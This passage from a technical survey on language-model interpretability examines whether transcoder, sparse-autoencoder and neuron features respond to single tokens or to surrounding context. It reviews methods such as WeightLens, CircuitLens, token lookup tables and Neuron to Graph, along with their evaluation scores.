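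To test the method, they picked random features in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. They could use the weights and the features' activations, but they knew each token only by its position. At the position where one layer 8 feature fired, first-layer features whose top tokens were variants of the semicolon contributed strongly. A feature for years such as 1973 contributed from the position before, a feature for surnames from the position before that, and an opening parenthesis from further back. They guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

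This feature needs both a particular token and particular surroundings, and the tracing recovered both. However, the study was not fully blind, because first-layer features mostly stand for single tokens, and anyone who can see which of them are active can almost read the text. The team therefore barred themselves from using that information in six of their case studies.

Sometimes the fixed weights alone are enough to find what triggers a feature from another position. GPT-2 Small should complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues took the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across a hundred such prompts, and traced their weights back through one attention head in layer 9 to the first layer. The most strongly connected first-layer features had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only a hundred of the more than 50,000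 tokens in the vocabulary are such numbers.

### How WeightLens builds a token description

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned these fixed products into an automatic procedure called WeightLens. It works through the layers in order and does the following for each transcoder feature:

1. Project the encoder vector onto the embedding, and keep the tokens whose scores are outliers. The threshold is 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 Small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
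2. Compute the fixed product with every feature in the earlier layers, keep the outliers beyond 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that already describe those earlier features to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate through the model by itself, and keep it only if it activates the feature.

A final step merges word forms such as "prepare" and "preparing". The description can also include tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but the procedure cannot validate those.

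The first two steps let through a lot of noise. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's tokens would exceed the first threshold by chance. A Gemma transcoder has about 16,000 features per layer, so about 22 features in each earlier layer would exceed the second threshold by chance. The procedure therefore relies heavily on the third step.

Superposition makes the problem worse. When vectors outnumber the dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so even unrelated features have nonzero products. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls the resulting connections interference weights and tests ways of filtering them out of a toy model. When the connections were ranked by the paper's own method, the model did better with only the top-ranked ones than with all of them, so some connections made it perform worse.

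Another remedy is to weight each product by how often the two features are active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the results can differ widely from the raw weights and then depend on the choice of corpus, a dependence WeightLens was meant to avoid.

A layer 20 feature in Gemma-2-2B shows why the second step is needed. The feature fires on variants of the word "all", but the top tokens in its direct projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest fixed connections is to a layer 18 feature, whose projection gives "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens passes those tokens to the layer 20 feature as candidates.

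Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these connections with an attribution graph, which shows how much each component contributes on one specific prompt. On "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature. The embedding of "all" contributed slightly more, 8.91, even though "all" was not among the top tokens in the direct projection. This difference may arise because the graph also counts paths through attention heads, which the projection leaves out. For the layer 18 feature, the embedding contributed 60.67 and the next strongest source 8.39. Both features are word detectors, but the direct projection shows this only for the layer 18 feature.

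The third step can also remove too much. For example, one layer 3 feature fires on the token "receptor" and on plotting commands in Python code. WeightLens finds and validates "receptor". It also finds a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discards those tokens because they don't activate the layer 3 feature by themselves. The resulting description is correct about "receptor" but omits the code. The description on Neuronpedia, a public library of features, mentions only the Python code.

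Validation therefore shows only that a token is enough to activate the feature when nothing surrounds it. This is narrower than a token-level account, because the same token might fail to activate the feature in some sentences, and other tokens might activate it only in context.

### Which features receive a description

WeightLens produced a validated token description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share is high in the early layers, drops in the middle layers and partly recovers later, while GPT-2 has no such drop. Many features in later layers link a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

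The remaining features may lack descriptions for reasons other than needing context. A token may reach a feature through many weak connections, none of which is an outlier, or the earlier features that carry the token may have no descriptions to pass on. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe most features in layer 12 of Gemma, the worst layer, as contextual, but there is a direct sign that a feature needs context only when a plausible candidate token fails the single-token run. The percentages are best taken as the share of features for which this procedure found at least one sufficient token.

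WeightLens finds few token features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, even though it can follow a token through a change of coordinates, which a direct projection can't do. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the cause of this dip is rotary position encoding, which both models apply inside attention and GPT-2 does not. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in size, age and training data.

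### Scoring the descriptions

To evaluate the descriptions, they used four measures from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). All four use a second language model as a writer or judge.

Clarity tests whether someone could activate the feature by following the description. The second model writes texts that fit the description. The score is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than an ordinary text does. If P is 0.9, clarity is 0.8.

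Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text. The second model rates whether each sample expresses the described concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the test drops the partial cases. Purity uses the same ratings but measures how many of the strongest activations fall on samples that express the concept, so it is low when the feature also fires on unrelated things. Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The test scales the feature's activation by various factors and records the largest increase in how often the concept appears in the model's continuations, as a fraction of the possible increase.

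Puri and colleagues give an example of a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". The description scores well on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. It scores poorly on clarity because texts written about belts rarely use the idiom. A description that names only one word of an n-gram can therefore score well on two of the four measures.

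On about 250 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B, WeightLens did better than two activation-based baselines on clarity and worse on purity, at every layer tested. Both baselines are descriptions that a language model wrote after reading text that strongly activates the feature. One set comes from Neuronpedia, and the other, MaxAct*, from a method by Puri and colleagues. The mean scores for five of the ten layers were:

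| Layer | Clarity: WeightLens | Clarity: Neuronpedia | Clarity: MaxAct* | Purity: WeightLens | Purity: Neuronpedia | Purity: MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

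WeightLens has an advantage on clarity partly because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature by themselves, and the second model then writes texts around those tokens. The purity scores are more relevant to whether features represent words or context. Even where WeightLens found a valid trigger, the feature often fired strongly on text unrelated to the listed words. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as a sign that many of these features also depend on context. Faithfulness was close to zero for every method and never above 0.15, so we can learn very little from these scores about how the features affect the output.

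Features without a WeightLens description also had poor descriptions on Neuronpedia. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that most interpretable features are token-based. The result fits that view, but it could also be that contextual features have regular patterns that are harder for a language model to summarise from examples, or that some of these features have no pattern at all.

WeightLens doesn't apply directly to SAEs because it needs features that stand in for the MLPs. Liu and Deng's counts, made with direct projections, therefore don't include this tracing and may leave out features like the layer 20 one for "all".

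### Does a transcoder's wiring belong to the model?

A transcoder imitates an MLP, so its fixed products might reflect the transcoder rather than the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with matching encoder and decoder vectors. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58 to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size.

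The other features are harder to tie to the MLP. They vary more from one training run to the next and stay closer to their random starting values. They also don't match how the real MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Copies of neurons are rare in early layers, where a chain like the one for "all" starts. This problem doesn't affect the tokens that WeightLens validates, because the single-token run shows directly that they activate the feature, but the route WeightLens traces from the token to the feature is less certain.

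However, single neurons cannot fully replace transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and selected the transcoder features and the neurons that best detected each one. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text in a web corpus that most strongly activated the transcoder feature was the phrase itself. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though their activations distinguished text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly. The "social security" neurons in Pythia fit this pattern, since they also fired on unrelated n-grams. Whether researchers find units for word pairs therefore depends partly on the kind of unit they examine.

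### Isolating the context that reaches a feature

For features that no single token explains, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second tool, CircuitLens, which needs text, unlike the first. It samples 100 passages that activate a feature, drawn from across its full activation range. In each passage, it uses the attention formula above to calculate how much every earlier token contributed through every head. It keeps the outliers and the token on which the feature fired, and masks the rest. It then groups passages that share contributing features and heads, and a language model describes each group from the masked text.

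The masking made feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B interpretable. The feature fires on names of things, but the activating tokens alone show no general pattern. The tokens that contribute through attention are words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an earlier mention of the same thing. The feature apparently marks references to something the text has already introduced. A list of current tokens could not express this, since almost any noun can refer back to something.

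A feature's effect on the output can be just as specific. Feature 91 in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs in scientific prose. It helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several tokens later.

CircuitLens also gives a rough idea of how the role of context changes with depth. In layer 0, passages fell into an average of 1.05 groups per feature, so nearly every feature had one simple cause. The average was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These averages can overstate how many meanings a feature has. With the usual settings, the tool divided one feature for colour words into groups such as white clothing and green or black containers, although a single description would have been better.

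When CircuitLens and MaxAct* used the same corpus of 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens's descriptions, which are based on contributing tokens, scored much higher on clarity in some layers, such as layer 4 (0.81 against 0.55). In layer 12, CircuitLens scored only 0.27, against 0.17 for MaxAct* and 0.14 for Neuronpedia. Knowing which context tokens reached a feature evidently helps, but all of these methods still describe most layer 12 features poorly.

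### A table of words for the neighbours

CircuitLens has to run the model on a corpus because attention weights change with the text. For some heads, the weights change so little that no corpus is needed. Gibson (2025) used such heads in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* to find neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text.

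The analysis begins by splitting the attention weight on position i into two factors:

weight on i = pos_i × content(x_i) / Σ_k pos_k × content(x_k)

The first factor, pos_i, is the weight that the position would get if all tokens were identical. The second scales that weight up or down depending on the token there. The split is only approximate because GPT-2 normalises the sum of the token and position vectors, but the approximation typically puts just 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

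The denominator is the obstacle because it depends on every token in the text, so the effect of one word changes with all the others. But six of the twelve heads in this layer spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. Their denominators are stable because they are averages over many tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly over 100 independently drawn tokens, the denominator would vary only a tenth as much as the content factor of a single token.

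Gibson therefore measured the denominators once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as constants. The six heads' combined input to a neuron then becomes a weighted sum:

input from context ≈ Σ_i pos_i × c(x_i)

Here c(x_i) is a single number for each vocabulary token, computed from the weights and the stored denominators. It combines how strongly the heads attend to that token with how well the information they carry from it matches the neuron's input weights. Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of the context window, calculated c for every token, and selected neurons for which at least 20 tokens had large values.

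The words with the highest values for neuron 704 include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "colour", and those with the lowest include "favor", "Center", "color", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. It was inactive throughout the calibration text, so its role was inferred from the weights rather than from examples. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or code.

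Some entries in the table reflect the tokeniser more than the language. "Recogn" is near the top of the Commonwealth list, while the whole tokens "recognize" and "recognized" are near the bottom. GPT-2 probably splits "recognise" into "recogn" and an ending, which would make the fragment a good sign of British text.

On 1,000 random web texts, the weighted sum had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' true input to the selected neurons, and left about 14% of that input's variance unexplained. It does worse on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words, such as the Bible, where it consistently underestimated the input to the neuron for religious text. Gibson limits the method to the first layer and to models without rotary position encoding, because with that encoding a head's preference between two tokens might change with their positions.

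A unit's activation can therefore have a purely lexical explanation even if it doesn't depend on the current token. Suppose a neuron received only this weighted sum. It might fire equally on "the", "of" and "walked" in a British newspaper and on none of them in an American one. A table indexed by the current token would explain very little of its activation, but a table of the same size applied to the neighbouring tokens would explain most of it. Like the feature for passages about pets, the neuron would depend on context but not on how the words combine. Shuffling the preceding text would barely change the sum, since the position weights fall off slowly with distance.

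The model's actual neurons also receive the current token's embedding and the output of the other six heads. Gibson's accuracy figures cover only the input from the six broad heads, with "the" in place of the current token, so they don't measure how much the current token affects neuron 704.

### One predicted word, several contexts

Attention in late layers can supply more specific context. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large that each promote one particular word, like the "an" neuron described earlier. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They calculated each attention head's contribution as the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and looked for heads that contributed strongly on some prompts but not on others.

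One neuron promotes "as". A certain attention head activates it in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Another neuron promotes "number". One head activates it for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number". Each of these neurons represents a word when judged by its output weights, but different heads activate it in several unrelated contexts where that word is likely to come next.

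It is less clear how common such tidy cases are. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head contributes, then use it to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, the average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the "as" and "number" heads are clearly among the best examples.

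Removing a head lowered the word's probability more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. These effects were also small, perhaps because other heads do the same thing or compensate when one is removed.

GPT-4 consistently failed to explain one group of heads. These heads contribute when a phrase from earlier in the prompt is being repeated and the neuron's word is due to come next. GPT-4 tended to attribute their activity to longer or more complex prompts. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the active prompts had no words in common. These heads depend on a match between two parts of the text, which a table of words cannot express, whether it applies to the current token or to its neighbours.

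## Predicting activations from a table of tokens

Gibson computed a table of words from a model's weights. Researchers can also run the model to fill in a table with one number for each token, then use it to predict a unit's activations on new text. The table describes the unit well if the predictions are accurate, while poor predictions mean that something other than the current token affects the unit. The method works at any depth because it needs only the activations.

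### Building and scoring the table

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a training corpus, and record the unit's activation f and the token t at each position.
2. For each token, store the average of f over all its occurrences.
3. Run the model on other documents, and predict the stored average wherever the token appears, whatever surrounds it.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

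The table should be tested on different documents from the ones used to build it. An article about rivers uses "bank" in the same sense throughout, so a table built on half of the article would predict activations in the other half better than in text that uses "bank" in other senses.

The usual scores are the variance explained and the correlation. The variance explained is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of f. With enough text of the same kind, it approaches the token share of variance. The correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so it can be higher. For example, unit B from earlier fires at 4 on "bank" in river text. If half of the "bank" tokens in the training corpus come from river text, the table stores 2 for "bank". On test documents about rivers, it predicts 2 wherever the unit fires at 4, and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is 1, but the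 variance explained is only about 0.75 if "bank" is a rare word.

Rare tokens are the main reason to use separate test documents. If a token occurs once in the training corpus, its stored average is that single activation, so a table tested on the same corpus predicts it perfectly. Even if a unit's activations were pure noise, a table of K tokens built from N positions would appear to explain about K/N of the variance at those positions. With 20,000 distinct tokens among 100,000 positions, that is 20%.

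On new text, rare tokens have the opposite effect and make the table look worse than it should. If W is the variance of a unit's activations on one token, an average over n occurrences predicts new activations with an expected squared error of W(1 + 1/n). The error is 1.01W for a token seen a hundred times and 2W for a token seen once. For very rare tokens, the unit's overall average can be a better guess than the token's own average.

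One remedy is to set a minimum count. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) leaves out words that appear in fewer than five different contexts, and *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) requires at least 50 occurrences. This makes the averages more reliable, but the analysis then misses any unit that detects a rare name or technical term.

A very common token can distort the score too. Voita and colleagues excluded the marker that opens each text from their analysis of OPT because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. Suppose a unit's activation is 50 on this marker, which occurs once every 500 tokens, and its activations on all other tokens have a variance of 1, due entirely to context. The marker adds about 5 to the variance, so the table explains more than 80% of the total even though it predicts none of the variation on ordinary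 words.

### Random text or the strongest examples

Most units are inactive most of the time, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues faced this problem in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), when they had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran the model on 50,000 texts and used the 20 that activated a neuron most to produce a written explanation. Another language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text. This procedure is known as simulation scoring, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team reported scores on random text alone and on random text mixed with examples that activated the neuron most.

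Mixing the strongest examples with random passages ensures that the unit fires somewhere in the test, but it favours explanations that name only a word. In unit B's strongest examples, every "bank" is a river bank, so a table that lists only "bank" gets a correlation of 1. On a large random sample, the correlation is about 0.71 if the word is rare and half of its occurrences are in river text. Adding a few random passages to the strongest examples hardly helps, because they probably won't contain "bank" and so only test whether the table can separate "bank" from other words. Testing whether it can separate the two kinds of bank would require passages that contain "bank" but leave the unit inactive.

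Later tests have the same weakness. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, has a language model predict from a feature's explanation which of 14 passages activate it. Two of the passages are among the feature's strongest examples, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The random passages rarely contain the feature's trigger word in an unusual context.

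Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which measures whether the predicted activations can stand in for the real ones inside the model:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much replacing the neuron's activations changes the model's next-token probabilities. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than fixing the neuron at its overall average. One could score a token table the same way. Because this test takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

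### The table beside written explanations

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the top entries of that table. Scores were generally low and fell with depth. In layer 10, for example, the average score was 0.147 on the mixture of random text and strongest examples. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting, according to OpenAI.

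The comparison can show whether an individual neuron depends on context. A table of averages built on enough text is the best possible token-level account, so a written explanation that predicts activations more accurately must capture something about the surrounding text. If the table is more accurate, the reason is less clear. The neuron may respond to a long list of unrelated tokens that no short description can cover, or GPT-4 may have written a poor explanation. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, found many of its more interesting neurons by comparing them with token baselines, including neurons that respond to similes. A table would probably predict the activations of these neurons poorly because words like "as" and "like" also occur in many sentences without a simile.

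The fall in scores with depth is weaker evidence that later neurons depend on context. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team also searched layer 10 for directions that combine several neurons, adjusting each direction to raise its explanation score. The directions they found averaged 0.718, though a rise was expected because the search optimised the score. Since these directions come from the same layer and hold no information that its neurons lack, the neurons' low scores depend partly on which units the team chose to explain.

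### Storing the tokens that come before

A table can also store a run of tokens in each entry. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared tables of single tokens and tables of longer runs against a method that works out how much context each neuron needs. They studied a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer and an activation function designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret.

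Their method starts with texts that strongly activate a neuron and finds the token where the activation peaks. It cuts each text down to that token and the shortest stretch before it that keeps at least half the activation. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank to see which ones matter. It swaps those for likely alternatives from another language model and keeps the swaps that still activate the neuron. The result is a tree of patterns, each with an activating token, the earlier tokens it needs, and wildcards for the rest.

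For every neuron, Foote and colleagues took the 20 texts that activate it most, using ten to build the tree and the tables and the other ten to test them. They counted a neuron as firing when it reached half of its highest known activation. Precision is the fraction of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the fraction of real firings that the method predicted.

| Layer | Single tokens: precision | Single tokens: recall | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Six-token runs: precision | Six-token runs: recall |
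|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The single-token table predicts at least about four-fifths of the firings in every layer, so neurons mostly fire on tokens they already fired on in the ten training texts. But most of the firings it predicts don't happen, even in the first layer, so neurons usually fire on only some occurrences of those tokens.

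These figures exaggerate the role of context because the table stores the highest activation seen on each token instead of the average. One strong activation on "the" makes it predict a firing on every later "the". For unit B, the table would predict a firing on every "bank", with a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2 on evenly split text. A table of averages would be less likely to predict a firing on tokens that only occasionally activate a neuron.

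The tree is more precise than the single-token table in every layer, and its recall is only slightly lower in the first two. But in layer 5, more than 60% of the tree's predicted firings are wrong. The six-token table is rarely wrong but misses most firings, because the current token and the five before it must match exactly. Its recall doubles between the first layer and the last. Foote and colleagues link this to the longer, more specific contexts needed to activate later neurons. Recall may also rise because the strongest examples of some later neurons repeat the same passage, as happened with the German fragment "Schönhe" in Pythia.

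Some neurons show why a fixed length works poorly. One in layer 4 activates only when "category: reptiles" appears nearby, and it also responds to "idae", an ending in names such as "Gekkonidae", at varying distances further back. Another fires on almost any token in a repeated sequence, so no list of n-grams can describe it fully. Nor could a table of words describe the attention heads in GPT-2 Large that respond to repeated phrases.

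Voita and colleagues instead measured how few n-grams cover at least 95% of a neuron's activations in the first half of each OPT model, where neurons fire more rarely. In the largest models, one to five tokens are enough for a substantial proportion of neurons. Token detectors, which must meet a stricter standard, make up only about 0.2% of the neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model. The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover over 10,000, so different layers mostly detect different tokens. Results for runs of two and three tokens were similar, but the gap between large and small models was even wider.

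In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of text. Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A token table for such a neuron contains only zeros, which is correct for the sample but does not show what the neuron responds to.

These models are now old, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) later applied the tree method to sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. It used the method because overly broad written explanations tend to have good recall but poor precision, and precision is very expensive to measure when GPT-4 makes the predictions. The paper also notes that precision and recall don't measure how strongly a feature fires, so features that are active very often are easy to predict even if nobody understands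 why their activation rises and falls.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applies the tree method to a Qwen model, using an autoencoder that learns features of whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Under the tightest of three sparsity settings, unrelated patterns ended up in the same feature and the trees predicted activations less well. The loosest setting gave the best predictions on every benchmark. How well a list of text patterns describes a feature therefore depends partly on how many features the autoencoder may use at once.

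### Testing properties instead of words

A table may predict a unit's activations well without making clear what its tokens have in common. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by running several hundred variance tests, each based on a yes-or-no label, on GPT-2 neurons.

Some labels depend only on the token, such as "all capitals". Such a label cannot explain more variance than the full token table, but it can replace thousands of entries with one rule. Some neurons fire most strongly on the token for a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. The tests found these neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. A token table would predict their activations well, but they represent spelling rather than a word or a concept.

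Other labels come from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. A word like "run" can be a noun or a verb, so these labels depend on the sentence and can remove more variance than a token table. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms throughout the network. Their topic labels came from the source of each text and from a statistical model of the corpus. They also found neurons that respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. A table with enough place names might predict such a neuron quite well, so the division between word and context is less clear here.

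Neurons that detect one word are mostly in the first two layers. Several neurons often detect the same word but respond differently to its variants, such as "on" with and without a preceding space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses these neurons to extend its embedding, which may not hold all the information it needs about a token. When they shifted the labels by one position, they found many more neurons that depend on the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6.

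The survey can't show how common each type is in the whole model, because the team started from the small minority of neurons that recur across training runs. Neurons with a clear pattern are probably overrepresented in that minority. Topics are also harder than words to test for automatically, so the tests would miss many contextual neurons.

### How many different tokens activate a feature

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activations spread over the vocabulary. If π(t) is the fraction of the feature's activations that fall on token t, then

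H = −Σ π(t) ln π(t)

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the entropy of the distribution of tokens a feature fires on to study whether features that track particular words are also the ones that change between training runs. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 100 tokens has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6.

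Ninety-six sparse autoencoders were trained on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, with only the random starting values changed. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature there. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

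Stable and unstable features both include a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. Stable features range from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express. Unstable features range from punctuation and formatting to short fragments of words. A feature can therefore be highly reproducible even if it represents a single word, and firing on many different tokens doesn't guarantee reproducibility. Unstable features differ from stable ones in that they tend to follow the surface form of text.

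The descriptions that another language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for each feature from examples support this. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

However, the accuracy check behind these figures was easy to pass. The team reports that 12 of the 14 test passages came from the feature's activations and two were random, so a judge that always answered "active" would score about 86%, above the 70% cut-off. Features trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores. The difference in wording is large enough to be informative, but any single description may be wrong.

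Unstable features may also be less meaningful individually. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. But as a group, the unstable features from different runs occupy nearly the same part of the model's vector space. Each autoencoder seems to divide this part differently, so a feature for words that begin with "Tor" may exist in one run and not in the next, even though both runs capture much the same information.

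Entropy alone can't show whether any of these features depend on context. Units A and B both have an entropy of 0, even though only B depends on river text, because the measure leaves out occurrences of a token that don't activate the unit. High entropy doesn't prove context dependence either. A feature for "words starting with the letter 'L'", one of the descriptions in the study, would fire on thousands of tokens, but a token table would predict it perfectly.

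More recent measures include how strongly tokens activate a feature as well as how often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) calculates the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. That share was above half for 30 to 78% of the candidate reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires one word and its variants to dominate.

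### Why whole vectors give a different answer

Ethayarajh found that a fixed vector for each word could explain less than 5% of the variance in the word's contextual vectors, on average. This held in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. The finding seems hard to reconcile with neurons that respond to one word almost every time it appears.

Part of the explanation is that the 5% figure measures something else. Ethayarajh collected a word's vectors from many sentences and calculated the share of their variance that lies along a single direction. Vectors for unrelated words also share some directions, so Ethayarajh subtracted the share calculated the same way for randomly chosen words. Before this correction, the share was about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

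The token share of variance compares the averages of different words, whereas Ethayarajh's measure is calculated for one word at a time and seems to leave out that word's average. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. For vectors that similar, their common direction should account for about 60% of their total squared length. The reported 30% is hard to explain unless the average was subtracted first, and the average is the natural choice for a word's fixed vector.

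Suppose "bank" and "shore" are equally common and their average vectors are 10 units apart. Each word's vectors have a total variance of 1 around their average, spread evenly over 100 directions. The variance between the two words is 5² = 25, so the token share is 25/26, or 96%. The best single direction explains only 1% of the variance within each word. So the same vectors can be almost fully predictable from the word and still appear almost fully contextual by the other measure.

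Even with the same measure, the result for a whole vector can differ from the results for its individual units. The token share of a vector is the average of its coordinates' token shares, weighted by their variances. Suppose a vector has 100 coordinates, and the token determines 99 of them, each with a variance of 1. The last depends only on context and has a variance of 900. The token share of the whole vector is then 99/999, or about 10%, although a token table would predict 99 of the 100 coordinates perfectly.

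Real models have a few coordinates with unusually large variances. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before analysing a vector, so that these few do not dominate the result. A neuron or feature depends on the vector's value along one direction, and the current token may determine that value even if it explains little of the vector as a whole.

The result also depends on whether the vectors are grouped by the current token or the next one. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* groups whole vectors near the output of several models by the next token, and finds that 79 to 91% of the variance lies within these groups in most of the models, and 69% in GPT-2 XL. So even the token that actually comes next accounts for a fairly small part of the variance at that depth.

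Adding information about the context can considerably change how well a table predicts activations. In the experiments in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), each text follows a hidden task that the model has to infer. With a long enough context, the task and the current token together explain most of the variance in the model's vectors, and they explain more in later layers. A table with one entry for each pair of task and token would describe these vectors well, but it would use context, and natural text has no such short list of tasks.

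### What high and low scores can mean

A low score means only that the current token is a poor guide to the unit's activation. For example, in the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten position neurons divide up all the positions in the input. A token table would predict their activations badly, but these activations don't depend on the meaning of the text either.

Some of the unexplained variance may have no useful interpretation. Because of superposition, one property can slightly change the activations of units that mainly represent other properties. These changes depend on the surrounding text, so they lower the table's score, but a description of the unit should probably leave them out. One way to check is to add likely explanations as predictors, such as the previous token, the position or the topic, and see whether predictions on new text improve. If none of them helps, the low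 score is not evidence that the unit represents meaning.

A high score is ambiguous for a different reason. In English, "Angeles" almost always follows "Los". A unit that activates on "Angeles" only after "Los" would therefore have nearly the same activations on ordinary text as a unit that activates on every "Angeles". A token table would predict both well, and more ordinary text would not distinguish them.

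A word can also activate a unit that represents the contexts where the word usually appears. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on prompts that imply a class of animal without naming it. The class word itself, when later given to the model, activated many of the same features as the prompts. For "fish", 23 of the word's 32 strongest features were among the 32 that fired most often on the indirect descriptions. For "mammals", the overlap was 15 of 32. A token table would list "fish" as a strong trigger for those 23 features, although the autoencoder learned them from texts that never contained the word.

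## Retraining autoencoders to separate token from context

Many SAE features respond mainly to one word, but the SAE is a separate network that learns its features from the language model's vectors. Training it differently might produce fewer word features from the same vectors. A count of word features describes the language model only if it stays roughly the same when the training method changes.

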